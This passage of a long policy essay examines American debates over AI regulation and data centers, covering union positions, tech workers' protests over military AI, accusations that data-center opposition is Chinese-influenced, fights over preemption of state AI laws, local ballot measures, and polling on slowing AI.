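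Some organizers want the building trades to change sides as well. Stephen Lerner, who helped lead the Justice for Janitors campaign, warns them in *It's Time for Labor to Join the Fight Against Data Centers*, published by In These Times, that a boom in union work can weaken a union. About 80 percent of construction workers belonged to unions at the end of World War II. In the 1970s and 1980s, he writes, building the Washington Metro took up so much union labor that non-union firms captured the ordinary jobs. This history gives the trades more reason to avoid relying on data centers than to oppose them. They could take the work and also organize the rest of the industry, though few have managed both.

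### Liz Shuler's middle position

Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, has to hold together a federation that includes both nurses and electricians. At Sanders's event in April, she attacked "this race that everybody seems to think we're in" and said it was reckless and dangerous to advance AI "at all costs" without protections for people. In June she rejected the moratorium, telling Punchbowl News that "we need the guardrails on AI" but "we just don't think that a moratorium is the way to get there."

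The two statements are compatible because Shuler objects to racing without rules, and a country can have rules and keep building. Her answer to the China argument is therefore that workplace protections would not make America lose its lead, which is the easiest part of the left's case to defend.

At the AFL-CIO's convention in June, delegates adopted *Resolution 7* (2026), in which they demanded that employers bargain over AI and that Americans build and run data centers "with union labor". They also wanted data center owners to pay their fair share of energy and water costs. National security was one of their reasons for keeping data centers in the United States, but they named China only when discussing trade, where they wanted to stop it from using Mexico as a back door into the American market.

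Unions also cite competition with China, but on trade they use it to argue for more rules, while technology companies use it to argue for fewer. The AFL-CIO calls for tariffs, requirements to buy American products, and labor standards abroad. Because the federation has asked for protection against Chinese competition for decades, it can't easily tell its members that the rivalry is invented, but it can argue that deregulation is only one way to compete.

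Sara Nelson, the president of the flight attendants' union, thought the resolution fell short. Its main weakness is that the federation has little leverage over Congress. Under the Moratorium Act, companies could not resume building until Congress had passed worker protections, so they would have a strong reason to stop opposing those protections. Shuler's approach lets construction continue in the meantime. She has to rely on collective bargaining and on state laws, which is one reason unions oppose federal preemption of those laws. Some states and cities now make employers disclose when they use AI in hiring or layoffs, according to Hsu, but disclosure, though useful, doesn't save jobs.

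### Tech workers and military contracts

Tech workers have sometimes refused to work on military AI. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the technology. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter in April 2018 that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. Whittaker, of the AI Now Institute, was one of the organizers. That June Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

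Supporters of Project Maven responded by pointing to China. Robert Work, who had set up Maven before he joined the national commission on AI, criticized Google for turning away from the Pentagon while it ran an AI center in China. He said the center's work would end up with the Chinese military. He was making a version of the danger claim, that China gains an advantage if American engineers refuse to work for their military, because Chinese companies can't refuse theirs.

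Later in 2018, many Google employees protested against Dragonfly, a censored search engine that the company was developing for China, and Google dropped it. The employees had now objected to helping either government do things they thought wrong, which answers the charge that they favored Beijing, but Work's military point remains. Chinese engineers can't safely organize such a protest, so the freedom to refuse does put more pressure on the American side. Defenders of the refusals can reply that this freedom is part of what an American lead is supposed to protect.

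The refusal failed to stop Maven because another company was willing to do the work, the same reason McManus gives about data centers. Palantir took over much of the project, and the Pentagon expanded the system. The refusal was more effective at changing Google, which kept its pledge on weapons for more than six years.

Employers became less willing to give way after that. In 2019, Microsoft workers objected to supplying the Army with augmented-reality headsets. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said the company would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected. In 2024, Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. China had little to do with that dispute, so Google could not have used the AI race to justify the contract.

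The race argument returned in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge on weapons. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two of its senior executives, justified the change by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military uses of AI at the start of 2024 and had all changed course within a year, which it attributes to Pentagon money. Both motives could have been at work, since a company that believes democracies should lead in AI can also want to be paid for it.

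Most of these workers had no union contract, so their power came from being hard to replace, and AI now threatens that. Smith (2026), in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, argues that they need forms of organizing that go beyond labor law and shop-floor issues. The largest recent action by AI employees was a letter that more than 1,300 of them signed in July 2026. It was milder than the Maven letter. The signers asked governments for international coordination and did not threaten to stop work. That request is easier to defend against the China argument because it doesn't require one country's engineers to hold back alone.

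### Terms for a compromise

Lawmakers have mostly tried to win over the building trades with labor standards. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, wrote his proposed data center rules with union leaders. Developers would have to pay the prevailing local wage, submit training plans and create at least 200 construction jobs. Plautz counts 12 states besides New Jersey that attach wage or labor requirements to tax breaks.

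Such standards can win union support for regulation, but they don't always. In Colorado, Senator Cathy Kipp added tax incentives to her bill to gain the unions' support, but they still opposed it, and she withdrew it. Labor standards also don't help pass a moratorium, because a guarantee of union wages is useless if construction is banned. If anything, they give the trades another reason to want construction to continue.

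Bernstein and Bloom (2026), two veterans of Democratic administrations, propose a more ambitious bargain in *The Data Center Pause We Need*. They would pause data center construction and use the time to negotiate. Builders would sign project labor agreements, which set wages and working conditions for a whole site in advance and forbid strikes and lockouts. Communities would get lower electricity and water rates, money for schools, and an independent body to enforce the terms. Manufacturers would gradually make more of the equipment in the United States, which now imports well over 95 percent of its servers.

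The last part would interest people who worry about China, because many of those servers come from Taiwan, and a war there could cut off the supply. It would also bring work to factory unions that get little from data centers now. But new factories take years to build, and the no-strike clause would take away the building trades' best leverage once construction began, so they would have to get everything they wanted at the start.

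Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* argues that public hostility has made construction unions more valuable to AI companies, so the unions can demand job protection and a share of the profits for other workers too. Developers are already offering more to get permission to build. Labor Notes reports that one promised $110 million for schools and amenities near a proposed site in Maryland, and local politicians still put the plan on hold. So far, though, construction unions have mostly asked for training money and union hiring, which benefit their own members.

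None of these bargains would pay electricians during a pause. The Moratorium Act would require future data center jobs to be union jobs, but that wouldn't help people who lose work because of the pause. Faiz Shakir, Sanders's chief political adviser, says that a short burst of good union jobs isn't worth "the decimation of many, many long-term jobs". Electricians who need the income now may reasonably want to know what the alternative is.

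The most direct alternative is guaranteed work on other infrastructure, especially the electricity system. The AFL-CIO already wants a bigger power grid, and Kunkel cites a Princeton study that found the high-voltage network would have to grow to three to five times its size to reach net zero emissions by 2050. CSIS's estimates suggest that each megawatt of new generating capacity takes about six person-years of labor, so building power plants totaling about 1,170 megawatts would provide as much work as the Michigan data center.

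The guarantee would be expensive. Data center construction was running at about $50 billion a year in April and, by Erlich's figure, nearly $80 billion in July. Private companies pay for it now, and the government would have to find or attract similar sums to replace all of it. The replacement work might also be in the wrong places. Kunkel notes that 72 of Indiana's 92 counties have banned or paused renewable energy projects. Union leaders would be right to insist that Congress provide the money before any halt began.

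Sanders would have a better answer on China if he added such a guarantee to his bill. China's advantage over the United States is in energy, and if the United States built power plants and transmission lines during a pause, it could connect new data centers faster afterward. The crews would also still be in the trade, which removes one reason America's lead might be hard to recover after a long halt.

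## The charge that opposition to AI serves Beijing

People who make the China argument usually warn that limits on AI would help China. In the spring of 2026, some Republicans and technology investors added that China was helping to bring them about. Interior Secretary Burgum had already compared a moratorium to a surrender flag. In May he said that opposition to data centers was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money", according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR story.

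Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, had already called Sanders a "threat to national security" in April. Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat Over AI Panel* reports that he said it in a Fox Business interview, as coverage focused on Sanders's plan to hear two Chinese scientists at the Capitol. The left-wing blog Crooks and Liars (2026) quotes him saying that "America Last Senator Sanders" had a history of embracing communism and had vacationed in the Soviet Union. Neither point concerns AI, and anyone passing on secrets would be unlikely to do it in a public discussion.

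### Benefit, amplification, funding and cause

Someone who says that opposition to AI serves Beijing may mean that China benefits from the opposition, that Chinese media or accounts amplify it, that Chinese money funds it, or that China causes it. Speakers often switch between these claims, but each needs its own evidence.

The claim that opposition to AI helps China assumes that limits on AI could cause the United States to lose its lead. Evidence for the claim is therefore about the effects of those limits, not the motives of the people who want them. A resident who blocks a data center because of the noise may slightly help Chinese companies without intending to.

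To prove amplification, researchers need to trace outlets or accounts to China, and the amplification matters only if Americans saw what those outlets or accounts published. To prove funding, investigators need to find money that went from the Chinese state, or someone acting for it, to a group campaigning against AI. A donation from someone who lives in Shanghai and admires the government isn't enough. Causation is the hardest to prove because it depends on what would have happened without China's involvement. If China had created the opposition, the opposition should have grown after Chinese messages appeared, and grown most where people saw them.

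### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's report

The most detailed case for the charge is the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*, published on May 18, 2026. The institute advocates mainly for the cryptocurrency industry but also promotes American computing infrastructure. Sam Lyman, who wrote the report, directed public policy at Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company, and later wrote speeches for Treasury Secretary Bessent. He describes three channels of influence: state media, groups funded by the businessman Neville Roy Singham, and wealthy European donors.

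Chinese state media has criticized American data centers openly. In October 2025 the broadcaster CGTN blamed "energy-hungry data centers" for higher energy prices in parts of the United States, and China Daily ran a similar article the following March. Lyman finds this suspicious because Beijing pays up to half the energy costs of its own data center operators. Beijing may be hypocritical, but WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* pointed out that American outlets have published a great many stories on the same subjects. Lyman doesn't say how many Americans saw the Chinese ones.

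His evidence about Singham is stronger. Singham sold his consulting company, Thoughtworks, in 2017 for $785 million and moved his business operations to Shanghai. Fox News Digital calculated that he channeled about $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. A 2023 New York Times investigation found that groups in his network shared staff and office space, reposted each other's work, and closely followed Chinese government positions. Tricontinental and CodePink belong to this network, and Singham's wife, Jodie Evans, co-founded CodePink.

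The money may have affected what CodePink published. Senator Tom Cotton's office (2025) said that about 25 percent of CodePink's funding since 2017, or $1.4 million, was linked to Singham. Lynch and Jacobs (2026) wrote for CBS News, in *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated*, that CodePink had been highly critical of China's human rights record but softened its stance soon after the money arrived. Evans's marriage could also explain the change.

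Lyman does not show that the money came from Beijing, however. His main evidence is from India, where the Delhi police charged in 2024 that the Chinese government was the "ultimate paymaster" of a Singham-linked news site, NewsClick. By the end of the report, Lyman writes that the payments "were judicially identified" as coming from the Chinese government, although a police charge is an accusation, not a judicial finding. Singham had earlier denied running a network for Chinese propaganda, according to Newslaundry's *NewsClick case* (2023). The sale of Thoughtworks would also have given him enough money to fund all six American nonprofits himself.

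The European donations are even weaker evidence for a charge about China. Lyman writes that six charitable vehicles with foreign ties have given American advocacy groups more than $2 billion. He names the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the Oak Foundation, which a British billionaire founded. He also cites a count of 12 groups opposed to data centers that have received over $39 million from foreign donors, mostly Swiss, British and Danish. If both figures are right, the second is about 2 percent of the first. He links Oak to Beijing through its grants to environmental groups working on China's overseas building program, including one based in Beijing, but that money went to China rather than coming from it.

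Six of the groups Lyman names signed the December 2025 environmental letter calling for a national moratorium. He traces their foreign money to Oak and Wyss, not to Singham. He also thinks it telling that Sanders introduced his bill only 107 days after the letter. More than 230 groups signed the letter, so they certainly coordinated, but groups often do that when they lobby.

The report says the three channels reached a "convergence on a single policy outcome", the Moratorium Act. But Tricontinental has argued against American chip controls since 2021, and the act would tighten them enough to end legal sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Beijing would have reason to object to that section. Lyman leaves open whether the channels formally coordinate, although his summary describes an "extensive, multiyear foreign influence campaign".

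In June, the institute published a sequel about the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which it calls the political arm of Singham's network. Psyop Anatomy, a website that maps the institute's findings, credits the party with 21 campaigns in 14 states that delayed, shrank or blocked about $23.6 billion of data centers. The campaigns include ten local moratoriums. Local governments had passed more than 500 moratoriums by August, so even if the party deserved full credit for those ten, it would account for at most 2 percent of the total.

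### Letters to the FBI and the Justice Department

Republicans in Congress soon took up the report. On June 4, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two colleagues wrote to the FBI's director and to David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who lead Trump's council of science advisers. They cited evidence that "strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns" against American AI and asked for a briefing by June 18, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* (2026). Guthrie was already more certain in a statement to The Washington Times (2026), saying Americans deserved to know "who is bankrolling the disinformation campaign".

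The letter also relied on a report by Power The Future, a group that campaigns for the energy industry. The report is mostly about national environmental organizations and the billionaires who fund them. Voters may want to know about their role, but funding from American donors is not evidence of a foreign campaign.

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote to the acting attorney general on June 10. His letter, *Cotton to DOJ* (2026), closely follows Lyman's report but leaves out some important details. Cotton writes that "various investigations have found" that the Chinese government ultimately funds the network, whereas Lyman cited the Delhi police for this claim. Cotton also repeats the figure of $2 billion from foreign-funded charities without mentioning that the donors Lyman names are European. Because he had just described a network "led by the Chinese Communist Party", a reader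 could easily assume the money is Chinese.

On July 21, six more House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate, in a letter published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026). They cited the institute's two reports, OpenAI's findings and Fox News. The three official letters sent in seven weeks all depend heavily on Lyman, so they are weaker evidence than three independent letters would be.

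The industry welcomed the inquiries. TechNet, a lobby group for technology executives, called the evidence compelling. NetChoice, a trade group, argued that Americans' anxiety about AI left them open to disinformation about data centers, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). Data center critics told Axios that the industry was using China as a bogeyman to distract from real local opposition.

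### What investigators have found since

The Justice Department is investigating Singham. CBS News reported in July that a federal grand jury in Manhattan had first looked for violations of the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people to register if they try to influence American policy on behalf of a foreign government or other foreign principal. It then also examined whether he had unlawfully moved money through nonprofits and lied on their tax forms. No charges appear to have followed by early December. A tax charge against him would not show that Beijing paid anyone to oppose data centers.

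The House Ways and Means Committee subpoenaed Tricontinental, The People's Forum and BreakThrough News on July 21. Its chairman, Jason Smith, said in the committee's *Chairman Smith Issues Subpoenas to CCP-Linked Singham Network Nonprofits* (2026) that the three had "stonewalled" his investigation for months. The committee wants to know whether tax law needs to change. It has published figures for Singham's gifts, including $22 million to The People's Forum between 2017 and 2022, but these do not show where he got the money.

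The People's Forum acknowledged Singham's support in 2021, when it called him "a Marxist comrade" who had given away most of his wealth. *71 Organizations in Solidarity With The People's Forum Against House Investigation*, a statement published by the New York Immigration Coalition, compared Smith's language to that of the McCarthy era. Rania Khalek, a journalist at BreakThrough News, wrote that Congress had subpoenaed her newsroom "for Doing Journalism". Democracy Now! reported that the committee had demanded the outlet's internal communications. Khalek's objection to the committee's methods is serious, but it doesn't answer questions about Singham's relations with Beijing.

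### Accounts that almost nobody saw

The best evidence of covert Chinese activity came from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published the same day Cotton wrote his letter. It describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They wrote their prompts in Chinese, posed as Americans, and asked for short comments and cartoons about data centers raising household electricity bills. Accounts on X then posted these with links to real news stories.

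OpenAI did not say how many accounts it had banned. It found no evidence that the posts had spread much beyond the accounts that published them. It gave its lowest rating for reach to another Chinese campaign, which attacked American tariffs and seemed connected to false claims that ChatGPT had leaked users' data.

OpenAI's finding that the campaign failed is more believable because the company needs data centers and so had a reason to exaggerate the threat. Ben Nimmo, who leads its threat investigations, told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that he saw no sign the operators had succeeded in interfering in it.

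In August, X said it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about AI and energy policy. Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, looked for the posts in an archive of suspended accounts. He found 59 accounts that nobody had engaged with, and a search for one of their hashtags returned 90 posts, all from January, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. Some were the same posts OpenAI had described in June, so the two companies had reported the same campaign. X's announcement was viewed 3.2 million times, which gave the campaign far more attention than it had attracted on its own.

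Elon Musk owns X, and his AI business also depends on data centers. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a big technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. Researchers outside those companies have found little such propaganda. The analytics company Graphika spent a year tracking the subject and told WIRED that Americans were leading the online opposition. It did find Facebook pages with AI-made images against data centers, but people in Bangladesh ran many of them and may only have wanted advertising money.

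Linvill can't rule out that China secretly pays influencers, but he doubts it would need to, because the people complaining about data centers are real. He also thinks Chinese state media are more interested in praising China's data centers than in attacking American ones.

### Where local opposition comes from

The most specific accusation against local activists came from Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who was trying to build a data center called Stratos in Utah. O'Leary said his staff had studied internet addresses and found "two cells" working for the Chinese government. He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, which helps Democrats run for office. He also alleged that millions of dollars in Chinese money were involved.

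NPR checked the nonprofit's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, roughly what it had been for a decade. Gabi Finlayson of Elevate said, "We are certainly not a Chinese cell," and added that nobody paid the firm for its posts. O'Leary did not answer NPR's questions. The nonprofit has sued on behalf of five residents who say officials didn't consult them properly. O'Leary later agreed to shrink Stratos to a quarter of its planned size, after the president of Utah's Senate raised concerns.

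The timing is also evidence against China having caused the opposition to AI. The posts that Linvill found date from January 2026, a month after the environmental groups' letter. Nobody read them, so they could not have persuaded anyone.

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, attributes hostility to data centers to worries about jobs, water and noise, together with a "broader sense of class politics". He says in Ford School's *Green* that residents see data centers using local resources while the profits go to technology companies. The essay *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* argues that Americans distrust AI, big companies and new construction of almost any kind, and that some invent concerns to block projects or win concessions. If so, some of the complaints are wrong, but the opposition still comes from Americans.

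Many opponents are also unlikely recruits for Beijing. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, froze data center construction in August because the proposed projects would need five times the power the state could supply. He agreed that China was trying to influence the debate but said his decision came from listening to constituents and that "none of that has anything to do with China." Guthrie faces similar pressure at home. Less than two weeks after he sent his letter, Davidson and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* that local officials in his heavily Republican district had resisted data centers.

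### If China did amplify the critics

The Chinese posts complained mainly about the capacity auction run by PJM, a company that manages the power grid in much of the eastern United States. In these auctions, PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is high, and customers eventually bear the cost. This auction ended at the highest price the rules allowed and still fell short of PJM's reliability target. Even if the posts had reached millions of people, a researcher would find out whether data centers caused this result by studying electricity demand, and it would make no difference who had drawn the cartoons.

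Chinese propagandists, like industry lobbyists, would repeat a useful story whether it was true or false, so their repeating it isn't evidence either way. During the Cold War, Soviet broadcasters publicized racial segregation in the United States because it damaged the country's reputation. The Justice Department cited this damage in a 1952 Supreme Court brief as one reason to end segregation. Lyman and Cotton accept that Americans have valid concerns about energy costs and strained resources. If so, lawmakers can respond to Chinese amplification of these concerns by addressing energy costs.

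The source matters more when readers can't easily check a claim. Someone who reads in a Tricontinental pamphlet that Chinese workers are thriving should look for other evidence, since a group with ties to Chinese state media has reason to leave out unfavorable facts. Covert accounts can also mislead politicians about how many voters care. A thousand messages from invented Americans tell a senator nothing about public opinion, even if every message is accurate.

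None of this helps the critics answer the rest of the China argument. If a long moratorium would end the United States' lead, it would do so regardless of who the opponents are or who funds them.

### Why critics should disclose their funding

Left-wing critics often ask who funds their opponents. Sanders blamed campaign money for Congress's slowness on AI, and critics regularly point to the industry's super PACs. They can't reasonably object when asked who funds them. Disclosure also helps groups answer accusations. Alliance for a Better Utah could answer O'Leary largely because its tax filings were public. A group that conceals a large donor risks embarrassing the other groups that sign its letters, including those that have never taken money from abroad.

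Some donors have good reasons for privacy, especially when a committee chairman is calling activists agents of a foreign power. A columnist for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) worried that officials might next treat opponents of data centers as terrorists. Groups could satisfy most of the legitimate interest in their funding by naming their biggest donors and saying whether any money came from a foreign government. They would not have to hand over a newsroom's emails or the names of people who gave $20.

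Lyman proposes a law requiring nonprofits that advocate on policy to disclose funding from foreign sources. The law might not cover Singham, an American citizen, depending on how Congress defined "foreign". It would also miss most of the money the AI industry spends on the same debate. A rule covering large donors of any nationality, on both sides, would avoid these problems. Critics who want to know what OpenAI and Meta are spending would have as much reason to support it as Lyman does.

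## What the argument has changed in law, elections and public opinion

The China argument has had the most influence in the White House and the least in local politics. President Trump has used it to justify an order against state AI laws, but Congress has repeatedly declined to override those laws. In November 2026 voters in dozens of places chose to restrict data centers, though few of them based their vote on China.

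### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have preempted most state AI laws for ten years, meaning states could not have enforced them. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, had just held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He and other supporters argued that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies in their competition with China.

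Conflicting state laws cost companies money, but a strict federal standard would remove the conflicts as well as a weak one would. Where state laws differ without conflicting, a company can meet the strictest one and sell the same product everywhere. Competition with China is therefore a reason to make the rules uniform, but it isn't a reason to have hardly any rules.

The unions answered without mentioning China. Calemine (2025), the AFL-CIO's director of government affairs, wrote to senators on June 30 that the ban would block AI legislation in about 40 states. He thought a proposed compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was worse than the original, even though it halved the ban to five years. The compromise would have stopped courts from applying even long-standing common law to AI if that law put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on technology companies.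 A worker harmed by an AI system might have been unable to sue for negligence.

Blackburn abandoned the compromise, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Cruz and other supporters of the ban joined the majority once they knew they had lost, so fewer senators opposed the ban than voted to remove it.

By November, Republicans were trying again, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Trump wrote on social media that without a single federal standard, China would "easily catch us in the AI race". This time supporters hoped to use the annual defense bill, where an argument about a foreign rival seemed to fit better than in a budget.

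Liz Shuler's November 20 letter to the House for the AFL-CIO (2025) again left China out. She quoted a Gallup poll in which 80 percent of adults wanted to keep government rules on safety and data protection "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". This answered the China argument indirectly, by accepting that rules may slow development. It would not have satisfied a representative who feared what Beijing might do with the extra time. But preemption was one AI question on which Shuler's electricians and nurses could agree, and a debate about China would have led back to their disagreement over data centers.

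Congress left preemption out of the defense bill, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. The order described the United States as in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them.

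An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't repeal a state law. Congress can override state laws, and so can an agency if Congress has given it the power. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, has contested every federal attempt to override state laws since that December on these grounds. The order can still discourage a state that can't afford a lawsuit or the loss of broadband money.

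In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law that would regulate AI lightly and bar states from passing their own rules. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs a group that favors AI safeguards, thought this strategy was risky for the industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* quotes him as saying that if it failed, "plan B is Bernie at the moment".

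A bipartisan House draft in June offered more in return. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed to suspend state laws on AI development for three years, Roll Call reported. The draft would have required audits of leading AI companies twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trahan's later version would leave stronger state laws in place, Transformer reported in December.

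Supporters of a preemption law have used the China argument for about a year and a half, but no such law has passed. In that period, California and New York passed safety laws for frontier AI, and Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed California's.

### Why Washington is more receptive

Federal limits on AI have done no better in Congress than preemption, and the leaders who oppose them cite China as a reason. On September 15, 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. An article in China's state-run Global Times, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), cited a Reuters report of his remarks and used them to argue that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both want to contain China.

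*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how seeing AI as a race can make both the American and Chinese governments wary of binding limits, because the limits might restrain them more than their rivals. The paper cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang's view that China's lenient AI rules may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. If Chinese officials are lenient because they fear falling behind, China and the United States each give the other a reason to be wary of regulation.

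It is hard to tell how much the China argument has contributed to Congress's inaction. Johnson's party has also opposed regulating many industries that have no Chinese rival, and AI companies have spent heavily on elections. The argument may matter most to members who would otherwise favor limits on AI, such as Warner and Fetterman.

Local officials have less reason to accept the China argument. A county board has no responsibility for national defense, and the county's residents pay the local electricity bills.

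### New York and the ballot measures

In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, imposed the country's first statewide data center moratorium. Axios describes it as a one-year pause on hyperscale sites, the very large data centers that the biggest technology companies use. Developers can still build smaller data centers in New York, or large ones in other states such as Pennsylvania.

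New York's example could spread. Mitch Jones, policy director of Food & Water Watch, told The Washington Post that most people dismissed the idea of a national moratorium "out of hand" when his group called for one in October 2025. By August 2026, Michigan's Republican nominee for the Senate supported a one-year moratorium, and Pennsylvania's Republican nominee for governor supported a pause.

Reports of the local votes on data centers give different totals because some count only the November 3 ballot and others count the whole year. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 measures, 40 of them against data centers. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) explains that voters had decided six others earlier in the year, all against data centers. The total for the year is therefore 46 out of 47.

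Giella gives the larger figure but wrongly describes it as 46 measures that voters "helped pass" in the midterms, an error about both the date and the result. Only 27 of the 40 results in November were measures that passed. In the other 13, voters defeated proposals favorable to data centers, according to Bonatesta (2026) in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*. CNBC's description, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), wrongly counts all 41 measures as proposed restrictions.

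The 27 measures that passed included five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 40 results were only advisory. The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments.

The places that voted were not typical. In a September count of 38 measures, residents had put 31 on the ballot by petition, which they could do only where opponents were already organized. A statewide vote would be a better test of opinion, but none took place. Supporters of an Ohio amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July.

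The voters' reasons were mostly local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) listed electricity costs, local control and the speed of AI construction. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasized utility costs and pollution, and connected the results to years of campaigning by Black environmental organizers. Someone can vote to keep a data center out of Wilmington, Ohio, and still want America to beat China with data centers in Texas. Sanders called the results "an unmistakable message" to Congress and used them to support a ban on superintelligence, though the votes were about data centers.

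The same election could make preemption more contentious. Democrats were on course to control at least 50 of the 99 state legislative chambers, up from a minority, so a federal law barring state AI rules would now take power from more legislatures they run.

### Opposing a data center and slowing AI

Polls show that opposition to nearby data centers is high and has grown. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that it rose from 49 percent in March 2026 to 61 percent in July, and a Heatmap Pro poll put it at 75 percent in August, Jacobin reported. *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent were opposed, with majorities among Democrats, independents and Republicans.

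In a March Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults, 65 percent opposed "the building of an AI data center in their community". Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports that 72 percent cited electricity costs and 64 percent cited water use. A developer could meet both objections without slowing AI by paying for its own power plant and recycling its cooling water.

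AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults about the technology itself on September 24–28, 2026, and 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly. A quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that majorities in both parties chose "too quickly", with 54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats.

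More Americans want to slow AI development than to stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, respondents chose among four statements about what American AI companies should do. Forty-seven percent wanted the companies to slow down, while 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

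These results make it harder to interpret another September poll, reported in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), in which 68 percent of voters supported the Sanders-Casar bill. When Quinnipiac offered a slowdown as a separate choice, less than half that share chose to stop. Some of the bill's supporters may simply want Congress to act, and might accept less than a pause and a permanent ban.

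The public is most united on safety rules. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent would not. Because Quinnipiac included this drawback in the question, the answers are more informative than if it had only asked whether safety is good, but it didn't include who might benefit from the delay.

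### When the question mentions China

The mildest way pollsters have tested the China argument is to ask how much people care about competing with China. In the AP-NORC poll, about 80 percent of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. That was the lowest share for any of the six goals Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Respondents could rate every goal highly, so the poll doesn't show what they would give up.

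In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked voters whether they would rather have stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority chose the rules. Republicans were less favorable than other voters, but even with the warning about China, more of them wanted regulation than opposed it. The poll is the best evidence that the argument fails to persuade most voters when it is used against stricter rules. It isn't evidence of how they would respond to a pause, which would put much more of the American lead at risk.

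A forced choice also can't show how many people the warning persuaded. An older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked the same people twice whether they wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. About 19 percent did at first, and 33 percent did after considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The argument seems to have changed about one answer in seven, and two-thirds of respondents still did not choose the fastest development.

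Even that effect may be overstated, because people who hear a warning and then get the same question again can guess what the pollster is looking for. A proper experiment would randomly give half the respondents the warning and compare the two groups. It would also need a clearer warning, because "China might take the lead" is about danger, while "China will continue whatever we do" is about futility, and someone could be persuaded by one and not the other. On the evidence so far, some Americans change their answer when they hear about China, but probably not enough to overturn the majority for stricter rules.

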